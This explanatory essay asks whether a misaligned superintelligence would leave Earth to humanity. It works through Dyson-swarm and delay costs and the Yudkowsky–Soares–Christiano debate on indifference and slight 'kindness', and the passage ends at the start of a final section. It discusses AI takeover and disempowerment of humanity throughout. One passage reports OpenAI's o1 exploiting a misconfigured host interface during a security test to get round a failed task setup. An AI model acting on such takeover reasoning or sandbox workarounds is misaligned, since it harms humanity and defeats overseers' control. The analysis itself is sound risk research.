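# Would a superintelligence let humanity keep Earth, and could humans make the request understood?

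## What humans would be asking for, and what it would cost to grant

A superintelligence is an agent that far exceeds humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and engineering. Several AI companies aim to build one. People who work on AI safety have long argued about what would happen to humanity if the builders succeeded but failed to set the agent's goals, and nobody could make it do anything afterwards. Much of that argument is pessimistic. A more hopeful argument is that Earth is tiny compared with the Sun, which is itself one of an enormous number of stars, so perhaps humans could make the modest request to keep Earth, habitable and under human direction, while the superintelligence takes everything else.

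Some optimists think humans would not need to ask. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that "e/accs", people who want AI development to go faster, claim superintelligences will leave Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Asking is more cautious, since it allows that a superintelligence might need a reason to spare Earth.

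People mean different things by letting humanity keep Earth. Some mean Earth intact, with its oceans, climate and ordinary daylight, and with humans in charge. Others mean only that humans stay alive somehow. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that a superintelligence with a very weak motive to keep humans alive might still boil the oceans while people live on in a shelter, or as uploads (digital copies of their brains run on computers). A third group means a share of the wider universe. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a humanity left with a tiny part of the cosmic endowment, meaning all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Such a share could be vastly larger than the planet without including it.

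Greenblatt also says that a superintelligence would have to give up more to leave Earth intact than to keep humans alive in their bodies, and more to keep them alive in their bodies than to upload them. A request as loose as "let us live" could therefore be met with the least sacrifice by uploading people, the option that many of those asking would like least.

For the request to succeed, the superintelligence has to give it some weight, and humans have to get across what they mean by it. A superintelligence might understand the request fully and not care, or it might care about something close to humans and act on that in ways that appal the people who asked. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writes in the discussion under his post *But why would the AI kill us?* that he finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something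 kinda like humans". He doesn't count it as survival if the AI then builds an optimised facsimile of them.

An agent gives a human interest intrinsic weight if the interest matters to it for its own sake, and instrumental weight if respecting the interest helps with something else it wants. Horses had instrumental weight for humans who needed transport. Soares notes that their numbers fell dramatically once people had cars, and that the remaining horses exist because some humans enjoy having them around. An agent is indifferent to human survival, rather than hostile, if it values neither human survival nor human deaths for their own sake. It could still have instrumental reasons to keep people alive or to get rid of them.

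People usually explain how a superintelligence could be indifferent to its makers by citing the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The thesis is only about which minds are possible, and people who accept it still disagree a great deal about how often a given way of building AI would produce an indifferent mind.

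How much weight the request needs depends partly on what granting it would cost.

### The cost in sunlight

An expanding superintelligence is usually pictured building a Dyson sphere around the Sun. *Preserving the Sun from the Cold by a Perfectly Reflecting Dyson Sphere* (2022) defines one as a hypothetical construction around a star that collects far more of the star's light than a planet intercepts. According to *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), real ones would probably be swarms of very many separate collectors in orbit, rather than the solid shell people often imagine. A swarm that took all the Sun's light and made no provision for Earth would end photosynthesis there.

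The light that Earth needs is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of area πR², where R is its radius. By the time sunlight has travelled the distance d to Earth, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth therefore catches

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

of the total. With R at 6.4 million metres and d at 150 billion metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure and compares the request to asking a man with $170 billion for $77, though his point is that a low price gives nobody a reason to pay it.

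Keeping humans alive takes far less power than Earth receives from the Sun. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, according to *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so human metabolism equals roughly 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of its output. The sunlight reaching Earth carries about 200,000 times as much power as human bodies use.

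Most of the difference between 800 gigawatts and the sunlight reaching Earth is light that never becomes food. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* counts the light that heats the ground or reflects back into space, as well as the light that falls on farms and solar panels. The light that heats the ground keeps the oceans liquid, even though it looks unused. The 800 gigawatts would sustain people only if the superintelligence made their food and warmth for them. That figure covers survival in some kind of enclosure, but it is used too freely as if it covered keeping Earth.

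Even one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output may be too low an estimate, because it counts only the sunlight that reaches Earth and leaves out the effort of letting it through. The obvious method is to leave a gap in the swarm of collectors around the Sun. The gap would have to move with Earth, but collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth and would keep passing between the two. *If Anyone Builds It* grants that such a moving gap is physically possible but says it would not be easy to set up.

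A builder might prefer a permanent gap along the whole of Earth's orbit, a thin belt round the swarm as wide as Earth looks from the Sun. This belt would take up R/d of the sphere, about 4 × 10⁻⁵, or some 100,000 times as much as the travelling hole. But any collector on a tilted orbit crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice per circuit, so the collectors would have to turn edge-on at each crossing, or hover on the pressure of sunlight instead of orbiting.

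Both figures treat the Sun as a point, but it is over a hundred times as wide as Earth. For the whole solar disc to shine on Earth through a layer of collectors at Mercury's distance, the layer would need a hole with a radius of roughly 430,000 kilometres. That is about one part in 70,000 of the layer, and a permanent belt there would take about 0.7 percent. Nearly all the light passing through such a hole would miss Earth, and a second layer of collectors farther out could catch it. This could reduce the lost light towards one part in 2.2 billion, but it would require more hardware and coordination.

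A Dyson swarm may let some sunlight through even if its builders don't intend it to. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* notes that collectors on random orbits regularly block one another. If their combined area equals that of the full sphere, about 37 percent of the light passes between them. But Earth would freeze with only 37 percent of its sunlight, and the builders could add more collectors.

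The swarm could also overheat Earth. A collector turns some of the sunlight into useful work and radiates the rest as infrared, and most of the work ends up as heat too. A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit would therefore give off about as much power as the Sun. If the builders left a hole for Earth but let the waste heat radiate evenly in all directions, Earth would get its ordinary sunlight plus about the same amount again in infrared. A simple radiation balance gives a warming of around 50 degrees Celsius, probably more. This is why *If Anyone Builds It* warns that the panels would cook Earth unless someone aimed their infrared carefully.

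In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (2025), Ian Marius Peters calculated temperatures for a sphere made of solar cells and found that only one extending beyond Earth's orbit could keep the cells cool enough to work efficiently and also let life on Earth persist. His example sits at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, uses 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, generates 4 percent of the Sun's power and warms Earth by less than 3 degrees. Earth keeps its daylight because it is inside the sphere. But a layer of collectors that far out needs about 30 times the material of the same layer at Mercury's distance, so much of what a builder would give up to spare Earth is material rather than sunlight.

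All this assumes that the Sun stays intact. *If Anyone Builds It* also mentions proposals to lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants, which would capture far more of its energy than collecting its light. A gap in the swarm would not save Earth in that case, because Earth needs the Sun's gravity as well as its light. Sparing Earth would more or less mean sparing the Sun too.

### The cost in time

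Sunlight is probably the smaller part of what a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth to humans. If humans built it, it would start on Earth and build its first factories there. If Anyone Builds It points to the oceans as coolant for computers and to the planet's matter as raw material for space probes. Leaving these unused would slow the superintelligence's growth at the very beginning, when everything later depends on how fast it grows.

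Waste heat sets a rough limit on how much industry Earth's surface can support. Humanity now uses about 1.8 × 10¹³ watts. If industry on the surface gave off heat equal to one percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs, about 65 times present use, that heat alone would warm the planet by more than half a degree. Energy use would reach this level after six doublings, and two or three more would bring warming of several degrees. Beyond roughly that point, further growth would have to happen in space or it would wreck the climate.

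The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under *But why would the AI kill us?*, calls this sort of by-product "much more important" than the Dyson sphere. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow a superintelligence by "more like a month than a year", and he thinks MIRI's picture of very fast growth would imply a delay of hours or days. Greenblatt similarly estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks that even leaving Earth intact would lose the AIs well under a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, and that uploading humans instead would lose them something like a trillionth. These are guesses, since nobody has a tested model of an economy run by superintelligences, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

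The step from months of delay to lost resources is better supported. As space expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that everything humanity could still affect lies within 16.5 billion light years. That region holds less than 5 percent of the galaxies now visible, and it shrinks by about one part in five billion each year, according to Ord (2020) in *The Precipice*. A month of delay then loses about one part in 60 billion, and it would take five years to lose a billionth. So the loss stays well below Greenblatt's ceiling if his guess about the delay is anywhere near right. Ord adds that these limits assume the standard model of cosmology, in which expansion keeps accelerating. If that model is wrong, the loss from waiting might largely disappear.

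Energy hardly constrains the expansion. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) designed a programme that sends self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy from fixed launchers, and found that it needs only about six hours of the Sun's output. In those six hours, Earth receives as much light as the whole Sun emits in ten microseconds. Building the collectors and launchers is the slow part, and sparing Earth could delay it.

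A superintelligence that let humans keep Earth would also have to guard against them, because humans who built one superintelligence might build another. Soares argues that taking humanity apart would be easier than making everything robust against whatever it built next. Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans extremely unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Christiano seems right about the energy required, since a few monitoring machines per person need not use much more power than the person does. But humans also asked for Earth to be "under human direction", and an Earth policed that closely would meet that condition only in a limited sense.

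An AI could lose much more from the delay if it is impatient or in a race. If it values each year half as much as the year before, it loses nearly 6 percent of the value of everything it could get by waiting a month, however large that total is. Greenblatt allows that several AIs might compete to industrialise and fail to coordinate. If one contender's industry doubles every month and it pauses for a month for Earth's sake, it ends up half the size of its rival. Christiano makes the related point that in a conflict between AIs, a few days' difference in speed barely changes the total they all get but can greatly change who gets it. The estimates of a billionth or less hold for a patient agent, or a coordinated group, that has already secured its position.

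### A tiny fraction of what

Both sides of the debate often describe humanity's request as a trillionth or a billionth of something. These fractions mean very little unless we know what they are fractions of. A trillionth of the Sun's output could power every living human body more than 400 times over, but it would leave Earth in the dark.

On any scale larger than the Sun, Earth's share of a superintelligence's resources depends on how much it could reach, which depends on how fast its probes fly. *what are the claims arguments made in eternity in six hours*, a LessWrong page about Armstrong and Sandberg's paper, lists 116 million reachable galaxies at half the speed of light and 4.13 billion at 99 percent. It gives a rough average of 100 billion stars per galaxy.

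| The whole | A trillionth of it | Compared with the sunlight Earth receives |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ watts | About 1/450 |
| The Milky Way (100 to 400 billion stars) | 0.1 to 0.4 of a star | Hundreds of millions of times as much, if the star is like the Sun |
| Galaxies in reach at half the speed of light | About 12 million stars | Far more than enough |
| Galaxies in reach at 99 percent of the speed of light | About 400 million stars | Far more than enough |

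The lower rows show how asking for a share of the wider universe differs from asking to keep Earth. A trillionth of the universe would give humanity millions of suns, making it far richer than if it kept only Earth. But an argument that a superintelligence might spare a trillionth of everything does not by itself show that Earth would be included.

Delay would account for nearly all of what a superintelligence gave up by leaving Earth intact. With the fastest probes, a month's delay would forfeit about seven billion stars. Leaving Earth its sunlight would forfeit less than a billionth of one star, and leaving the whole Sun alone would forfeit only one. The month's loss is also only one part in 60 billion of everything in reach, so it may seem decisive to someone counting stars but not to someone considering the share lost.

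How much a superintelligence would give up by sparing Earth depends on the scope of its goals, which humans don't get to choose. If its goals cover every reachable galaxy, it would give up almost nothing, provided it is patient and has no rivals. If a few gigawatts would satisfy it completely, it would give up nothing, since it has no use for the rest. The hard case is a superintelligence between these extremes, which wants as much as it can get from this solar system and cares about nothing beyond it. Leaving the Sun intact would mean giving up most of what it wants.

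## The view that an indifferent intelligence would refuse

On the most hopeful view, humans would not have to ask for Earth because a superintelligence would prefer to live elsewhere. The solar system is large, and Earth is an awkward home for machines. It has rain, ice and mud, and its strong gravity makes it hard to leave. Asteroids have metal, hardly any gravity and constant sunlight. A writer who posts as mkualquiera defends this view at length in *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence). mkualquiera expects the machines to move to orbital platforms, the deep ocean and asteroids, and to want things that people have no use for. The human economy would return to crafts, care work and farming, and later generations might feel as if superintelligence had never happened.

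If this is right, humans only need Earth to be slightly less worth taking than everything else, even if the superintelligence doesn't care about them. mkualquiera points out that Earth makes up 0.0003 percent of the solar system's mass, and suggests that being "marginally harder to disassemble" than the rest would give humanity more time.

A builder who started with the raw material that is easiest to extract would leave Earth until late. Taking a planet apart against its own gravity requires about 40 million joules per kilogram for Earth and about 5 million for Mercury. Taking apart a small asteroid requires almost no energy.

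But even if an indifferent intelligence left Earth until late, it might still get to it soon. Nearly all the solar system's mass is in the Sun and the giant planets, which are mostly hydrogen and helium. Earth holds about half the rock and metal in the inner planets, and the whole asteroid belt has only about 1/2,500 of Earth's mass. If industry in space used up the belt and kept doubling, it would have used as much matter as Earth contains after about eleven more doublings, which would take less than a year at one doubling a month. Earth's gravity wouldn't be much of a deterrent by then, since the Sun puts out enough energy in about a week to take the whole planet apart. The Sun also contains thousands of Earth masses of heavier elements, but mining it would destroy Earth anyway.

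So using Earth's resources last protects Earth only if the superintelligence stops before it gets there. Earth might not be last, because, as commenters under mkualquiera's post object, a superintelligence starting on Earth could reach Earth's materials more easily than an asteroid's. One commenter imagines it blocking out the Sun for a year or ten years to gain the computing power it would use to learn to do without Earth. mkualquiera concedes that the transition would be extremely dangerous, that separation would fail if the superintelligence ran short of resources early, and that it would be best not to build one at all.

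The reasoning also has a gap unrelated to mining, because going to space doesn't require leaving Earth. People who move to a new country have to stop living in the old one, but an agent that can copy itself and its factories can expand in both places at once.

### Arnault's $77

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay argues against the claim that a superintelligence would spare Earth simply because Earth is a tiny part of what it could have. He compares this to expecting $77 from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, who has $170 billion. The $77 stands for Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault could give away that sum without noticing, but it doesn't follow that he will send it to you, and Yudkowsky says he won't.

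The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence as to Arnault. If it leaves a gap in its collectors so that sunlight reaches Earth, it has slightly less energy for everything else it wants to do. It will accept that loss only if letting the light through better serves something it wants, and having plenty of energy left over is not such a reason.

Even careless generosity wouldn't help much. Yudkowsky imagines Arnault spending $77 at a time on random things until his money runs out. He would pay for fewer than three billion things, and far more than three billion things cost $77. A superintelligence that spent its resources on random whims would similarly be unlikely to keep Earth habitable for humans.

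A little notation makes it easier to see what the comparison proves. Let R be everything the superintelligence could take, ε the fraction it would give up by sparing Earth, and u(R) how well its other goals go when it has R. Let w be the weight it gives to sparing Earth, for whatever reason, on the same scale as u. It spares Earth if

w > u(R) − u((1 − ε)R)

The right-hand side is the loss to its other goals. Optimists note that ε is tiny, which usually makes the loss tiny too. Yudkowsky argues that if w is zero, any loss is too much. So a superintelligence with no concern for humanity would refuse even a tiny loss, provided that more resources help it at all. The comparison with Arnault establishes this, and I can't find a good reply to it, but it doesn't establish whether w is zero.

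One objection is that Arnault does give money away. His family and his company pledged €200 million in 2019 towards rebuilding Notre-Dame, which is a few million times $77. Yudkowsky answers that he meant only that a powerful mind won't by default give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal in which it has no interest, not that Arnault had done no good in the world. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky thinks that whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to.

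That reply is enough to defend the comparison as Yudkowsky intends it. Arnault gave money to Notre-Dame because he cared about the cathedral or about how he would look, not merely because he was rich. The objection still works against anyone who goes further than Yudkowsky and reads the comparison as evidence that very rich agents generally refuse requests for a tiny share of their wealth, since the Notre-Dame donation is evidence against that claim. Arnault also has a reason to refuse strangers that a superintelligence would mostly lack. Millions of people could ask him for $77, and paying one would encourage the rest, whereas there is only one Earth for which humans could request sunlight.

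Yudkowsky complains that people who lose this argument tend to switch to claiming that superintelligences will love us as parents love their children, then go back to saying the solar system is large when somebody disputes that. He is right to insist on taking the two claims separately, because a larger solar system wouldn't make an indifferent superintelligence care about humans. One that already loved them could keep them alive with a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth, so it wouldn't need the solar system to be large.

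### What indifference would do to Earth

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* for people who think that an AI with nothing against humans would have no reason to hurt them. He argues that it wouldn't need one, because it would use the Sun's energy and Earth's materials for its own purposes, and humans need both to live. He said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that "we tend to die as a side effect".

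Soares responds that a superintelligence could take the energy in Earth's living things as well as the plentiful energy elsewhere. He argues that an indifferent agent would do so if the energy in living things exceeded the energy needed to collect it. People often conclude that this energy isn't worth collecting because they compare it with the energy in the Sun instead.

Christiano recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure in years. It seems roughly right for land. Life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it all would release about 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun emits that much in around 50 microseconds, so Christiano reasonably calls the biosphere's energy a rounding error to an agent that already has the Sun. But it is also about 35 years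 of humanity's present energy use, and an agent that had just escaped human control and had no collectors in space yet might find that well worth having.

Soares also responds to the objection that humans haven't killed all the cows. He thinks one of the main reasons we haven't is that we don't yet know how to rearrange a cow's matter into something more useful to us than a cow. If people learn to grow meat cheaply without the animal, he thinks the cow population might fall sharply. A superintelligence would be much better at rearranging matter than we are, so it would have less reason to keep anything in its existing form.

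People often explain this kind of harm by comparing it to a road crew pouring concrete over an anthill. The crew doesn't hate the ants, but it doesn't change the route for them either, because they were never part of the plan. The comparison separates indifference from hostility. It also explains why asking politely might not help, since the ants' problem isn't that they failed to ask.

The anthill analogy is less gloomy than it looks, though, if we treat it as a forecast. Road crews have destroyed many anthills, but ants are still everywhere. People have built on only a small part of the land, and they maintain forests and meadows for their own purposes. If superintelligences treated humans the way humans treat ants, perhaps they would occasionally destroy a city, and the rest of humanity would go on living as before.

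I think the reply to this is strong. Ants do well under human indifference because humans also need oxygen, rain, soil and mild temperatures, so we have selfish reasons to stop before we ruin them. A machine civilisation needs none of these, and oxygen and water mostly corrode it. A better comparison would be ants living on the site of a reservoir that is being filled by people who can live underwater.

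All of this assumes that the superintelligence is indifferent. After Christiano and others pressed him in the comments, Soares added a note to the top of the post explaining that it is about an AI that is "truly indifferent to humanity". He acknowledges there that this isn't enough to conclude that AI will probably kill everyone, because one also has to show that AI is unlikely to care about humans at all. He thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that survives its becoming very capable and reflecting on its goals, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. He points readers to other writing for the reasons.

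Christiano thinks this view leaves out the question that matters, which is whether the superintelligence would care at all. Sparing Earth would require so few resources, he says, that a tiny preference either way would outweigh anything the superintelligence stood to gain by taking it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident it wouldn't care at all. He does think an entirely indifferent AI might kill people for resources, but he finds other routes to mass death more likely, especially conflict between AI systems. Soares gives a low probability to humanity surviving but confined to the solar system with limited technology, which is close to what the request would get us. He also says he hasn't thought much about these outcomes because he cares more about what happens to the rest of the universe.

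### Whether a superintelligence would ever have enough

Even an indifferent superintelligence might leave Earth alone if it ran out of uses for energy. Yudkowsky admits that his argument depends on at least one superintelligence wanting all the sunlight, and that they might all stop at a few gigawatts instead. He gives several reasons to expect that at least one would want it all, but some are much better than others.

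The simplest argument is that companies have a commercial reason to replace a modest AI. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI gave up, Meta or some start-up would carry on. Yudkowsky observes that some people stop working once they have a million dollars, but Elon Musk did not. So hoping for modest superintelligences works only if all of them are modest. If there were twenty, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being modest, the chance that all of them were would be about 12 percent.

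Superintelligences would probably resemble one another because developers copy each other's methods, so modesty might turn up in most systems or in hardly any. A modest superintelligence that came first might also prevent others from appearing, even if only to protect the few gigawatts it uses. It would then have to police everyone capable of building a rival, including the humans who hoped it would leave them alone.

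Yudkowsky also argues that training AI to solve hard problems makes it tenacious. His example is a security test in which OpenAI's 2024 model o1 was supposed to break into a server, but the server had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the host machine, launched a new copy of the server and had the copy print the answer. He adds that the chess program Stockfish fights for every pawn without any human passion for winning, and that a version that let you have a pawn or two wouldn't be any simpler to build.

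These examples are good evidence of tenacity, but I don't think tenacity is the same as having unlimited goals. Stockfish plays relentlessly to win a game but has no goals outside it, and o1's task was over once it had the answer. An agent could pursue a small goal with enormous determination and then have nothing left to do. The argument is stronger for bigger tasks, since "cure ageing" or "make money" has a less clear endpoint than a chess game, and Yudkowsky notes that there will always be a little more profit in doing more.

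One objection is that some intelligent people are easygoing and don't seem to want the universe. Yudkowsky replies that nobody has ever offered it to them, so we can't conclude much from their failure to express preferences about distant galaxies. This seems right, but it shows only that we don't know what such people would do if they had the power. Yudkowsky accepts that some of them would do nothing.

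Yudkowsky's more technical reasons concern how limits on a goal might fail. A maximiser looks for the plan with the best expected result, while a satisficer accepts any plan that is good enough. A satisficer might still build a maximiser. If it wants to be 99 percent sure of having a gigawatt of power next year, building a maximiser and telling it to secure the gigawatt might easily meet that standard, and might take less work than the alternatives.

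This shows that being satisfied with enough doesn't rule out building something dangerous. A satisficer might not do so, since many other plans would also be good enough and its choice would depend on how it searched. A designer could also limit the energy used by the agent and by anything it builds, which would rule out the genies directly. Yudkowsky would expect an AI to lack such a limit unless somebody managed to build it in. He thinks goals that apply to everything an agent knows about are simpler than goals with added limits on space, time and effort, and that training tends to find the simpler ones. Nobody has tested this on a superintelligence. Training also consists of tasks that end, which might teach an AI to care about finishing them and not about the rest of the world.

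People who put their hope in limited appetites often run together two kinds of limit. A goal is satiable if some fixed amount of resources satisfies it completely. A goal is merely bounded if there is a ceiling on how well it can go, but more resources always bring it slightly closer. For example, take

u(R) = 1 − e^(−R/c)

where c is the amount of resources that gets the agent about 63 percent of the way to the ceiling. This never quite levels off. An agent with fifty times c, and with no concern for humans, would still take Earth's sunlight, because doing so would bring it closer to the ceiling by about 4 × 10⁻³⁰.

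Satiable goals can easily turn into bounded ones. Suppose a superintelligence wants only to keep one laboratory running for a billion years. The laboratory needs very little power, but more collectors, spare parts and defences would each make it a bit more likely to last. If the superintelligence cares about that probability, it will always want more resources.

So the objection that a superintelligence might have bounded goals doesn't succeed by itself. An agent with no concern for humans would still refuse the request, and even one with a truly satiable goal would have no reason to prevent its waste heat from cooking Earth. Bounded goals do, however, reduce the amount of concern needed. In the example, the agent spares Earth if w is above 4 × 10⁻³⁰. An agent whose satisfaction rises linearly with resources, reaching 1 when it has taken everything, would need a w above 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, about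 a hundred billion billion times as much.

In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes training AI systems to be very risk-averse. A risk-averse agent gets most of its satisfaction from the first resources it acquires, so it would prefer a modest share for certain to a gamble on getting everything. This would be most useful before any AI had taken over, when an attempt could still fail. If an AI had already taken over, risk aversion would reduce how much it lost by sparing Earth, but wouldn't give it a reason to do so. People who had failed to set a superintelligence's goals would also have little reason to expect that they had made it risk-averse.

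Yudkowsky's last reason is that a superintelligence would probably have many goals. Gradient descent trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to score better, and he expects it to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred goals. If even one of them could always be furthered by more energy, the superintelligence would want to enclose the whole Sun. If each goal had an independent 5 percent chance of being that kind, there would be a 99 percent chance that at least one was. With a 1 percent chance each, it would still be 63 percent.

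I find this the most convincing of the technical reasons, but it could also count against the view that the superintelligence would refuse. If training leaves an AI with a hundred accidental goals, one of them might involve humans. Christiano appeals to the same messiness when he says that there are many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. Yudkowsky can reply that many goals benefit from more energy, while very few require living humans on a habitable Earth. That is true of goals picked at random, but less clearly true of the goals of an AI that humans built and trained on their own writing.

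## The view that slight concern is likely and would be enough

A patient superintelligence that cared very little about humans might still spare Earth, if doing so meant giving up less than a billionth of what it could have. Christiano thinks an AI could easily care that much, even if its makers failed to give it the goals they wanted. He set out his reasons in 2023, in a long exchange with Soares.

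Christiano called the concern he had in mind "kindness". An agent has it if it spends some of its resources helping whatever weak agents happen to exist get what they want. Soares thought the word had too many other associations and renamed the concept pseudokindness. Enjoying the sight of cows isn't pseudokindness, because someone who only enjoyed the sight could replace the cows with prettier ones. A pseudokind agent wants the existing cows to get what they want, though perhaps only enough to make a trivial effort for them.

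Christiano begins with humans, who he thinks would collectively spend much more than a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weak agents. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is about $100 million and a trillionth is about $100. He says people would pay more than a trillionth for many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

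He then points out that human preferences are messy and differ both between people and within each person. If an AI's preferences are similarly messy, there are many chances for one of them to be kind. Suppose an AI has a million independent preferences of equal weight, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one is kind, and it would carry a millionth of the total weight, a thousand times more than a billionth. With only a hundred preferences, the chance falls to one in ten thousand. Nobody knows which number of preferences is closer to the truth. The preferences may also be much less independent than this example assumes, because one training process produces them all.

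Christiano also argues that hardly anything selects against such small amounts of kindness. An agent that gave up a billionth of its resources at every doubling would be only one part in ten million behind a ruthless competitor after a hundred doublings. So he thinks the kindness of a mind depends mostly on accidents of how that sort of mind forms. This argument is weaker if AIs are racing each other, since even a short pause to spare Earth could then be a serious disadvantage, though Greenblatt was fairly optimistic that AIs would coordinate before they boiled the oceans.

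Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky seemed about 90 percent sure that an AI would devote less than a trillionth of its resources to kindness. Humans, the only example we have of a smart mind, devote more than a millionth of theirs. He couldn't see what justified such confidence that AI would be a million times less kind. He thought good arguments might lower the chance of some kindness to 50 percent or somewhat less, but that a chance of about zero "seems like a joke".

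### Whether humans are good evidence about AI

Soares paraphrased Christiano as saying that the one type of mind we have seen was kind, so we should start with about a 50 percent chance that the next will be too. Arguments about the peculiarities of human history might reduce this to 10 percent, but not to 0.1 percent.

The 50 percent figure follows from fairly ordinary assumptions. Suppose you have no idea how common kindness is among minds. It might be anywhere from one mind in a trillion to all of them, and you consider each factor of ten in that range equally likely. You would then give a randomly chosen mind about a 4 percent chance of being kind. If the first mind you meet is kind, you can mostly rule out kindness being extremely rare, and your estimate for the next mind rises to 50 percent.

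This works only if the next mind comes from the same population as the first. If you think there is a one-in-five chance that AI resembles humans in the relevant way, and otherwise keep your original 4 percent, you get about 13 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, you have to be confident both that humans are almost no evidence about AI and that kindness was rare to begin with.

Yudkowsky is confident of both. He lists about ten features of human history that he thinks made us kind. People needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. They also had religions and believed in objective morality. Christiano reads him as saying that aliens might have a 5 percent chance of being nice, since they would be unlikely to share this history, and that AI has practically no chance.

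Christiano replies that a long list of causes makes kindness look less specific to humans. Other minds would have their own lists, and nobody has shown that ours is unusually good at producing kindness. His argument depends on how the causes combine. Suppose there are ten, and a mind has a 60 percent chance of having each. If kindness requires all ten, fewer than one mind in a hundred will be kind. If any one is enough, nearly every mind will be. Christiano thinks the causes on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions that add up. That seems right for at least some of them. Atheists, for example, are often kind to animals without being religious, although most of them grew up in societies that religion had shaped.

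Humans might also be picking out one of their own quirks and assuming that it is common among intelligent minds, as any species could. Christiano says this would be a fair objection to a prediction that AI would like art, since humans ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species building a powerful AI, kind or not, would wonder whether the AI would kill it, so humans didn't choose that question because of their own quirks.

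AI training gives some reasons to expect kindness that evolution didn't. AI systems learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and developers reward the systems for at least appearing kind. Yudkowsky doubts that this kindness would last. Evolution gave people appetites for sugar and sex that helped them survive and have children, but people now satisfy those appetites with ice cream and sex with condoms. He expects an AI's trained kindness to turn into something similarly far from what its trainers wanted. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky had just explained human kindness by pressures that looked weaker than those in AI training, and that humans had stayed kind in circumstances very unlike those in which they evolved.

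In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out another difference. Evolution couldn't make humans want to spread their genes as such, because until recently humans had no concept of genetic fitness. An AI will probably have concepts like honesty and helpfulness much earlier, and Carlsmith thinks this makes those concepts more likely to shape what it wants. He acknowledges that an AI could understand them without caring about them.

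Even an AI that behaves well almost all the time might not care about humans in a way that helps them. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, since it could have many reasons for acting that way. This is a good argument against using a chatbot's behaviour to predict how generous a superintelligence would be. But Christiano's argument requires only a tiny part of the good behaviour to come from real concern.

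Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped humans while they were fairly stupid, and has had little time to change them since they became clever. With more time, it might have removed their kindness to creatures that could never repay them. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes smarter.

He thinks this is a serious problem only if kindness disadvantages an AI in training. Much of an AI's training consists of tasks like fixing software, where there is usually nobody weaker to be kind to. Training an AI to win at business or war might be different. Christiano agrees that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it for long enough on cases where kindness was a serious liability. One reader who followed the exchange raised their estimate for kind aliens above 5 percent but remained pessimistic about AI, expecting it to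 understand kindness and behave kindly without valuing it.

An AI might also lose its concern after training by reflecting on it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that on reflection he might himself conclude that beings alive now deserve no more consideration than other beings that could exist. He expected different minds to reach very different conclusions. Christiano doubted that humanity would lose even 99 percent of its kindness to existing agents this way. A loss of 99 percent would reduce a millionth to a hundred-millionth, which is still ten times more than a billionth. An AI would therefore have to lose almost all of its concern for the loss to matter to Earth, which Habryka thinks might happen.

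Soares changed his view slightly during the exchange. He had said he wasn't sure he would be more than 90 percent confident that an AI's concern for humans, if it had any, wouldn't keep people alive. By the end he was "somewhat" more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least one in a thousand for this, but didn't give a final estimate. He remained much more sceptical that an AI would help people in a way they would endorse. That disagreement is about what it means to satisfy someone's preferences.

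In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They add that the book's title isn't a claim of complete certainty.

### What it means to care slightly

If Christiano is right and the superintelligence cares slightly about humans, whether they get anything depends on how it weighs that concern against its other goals.

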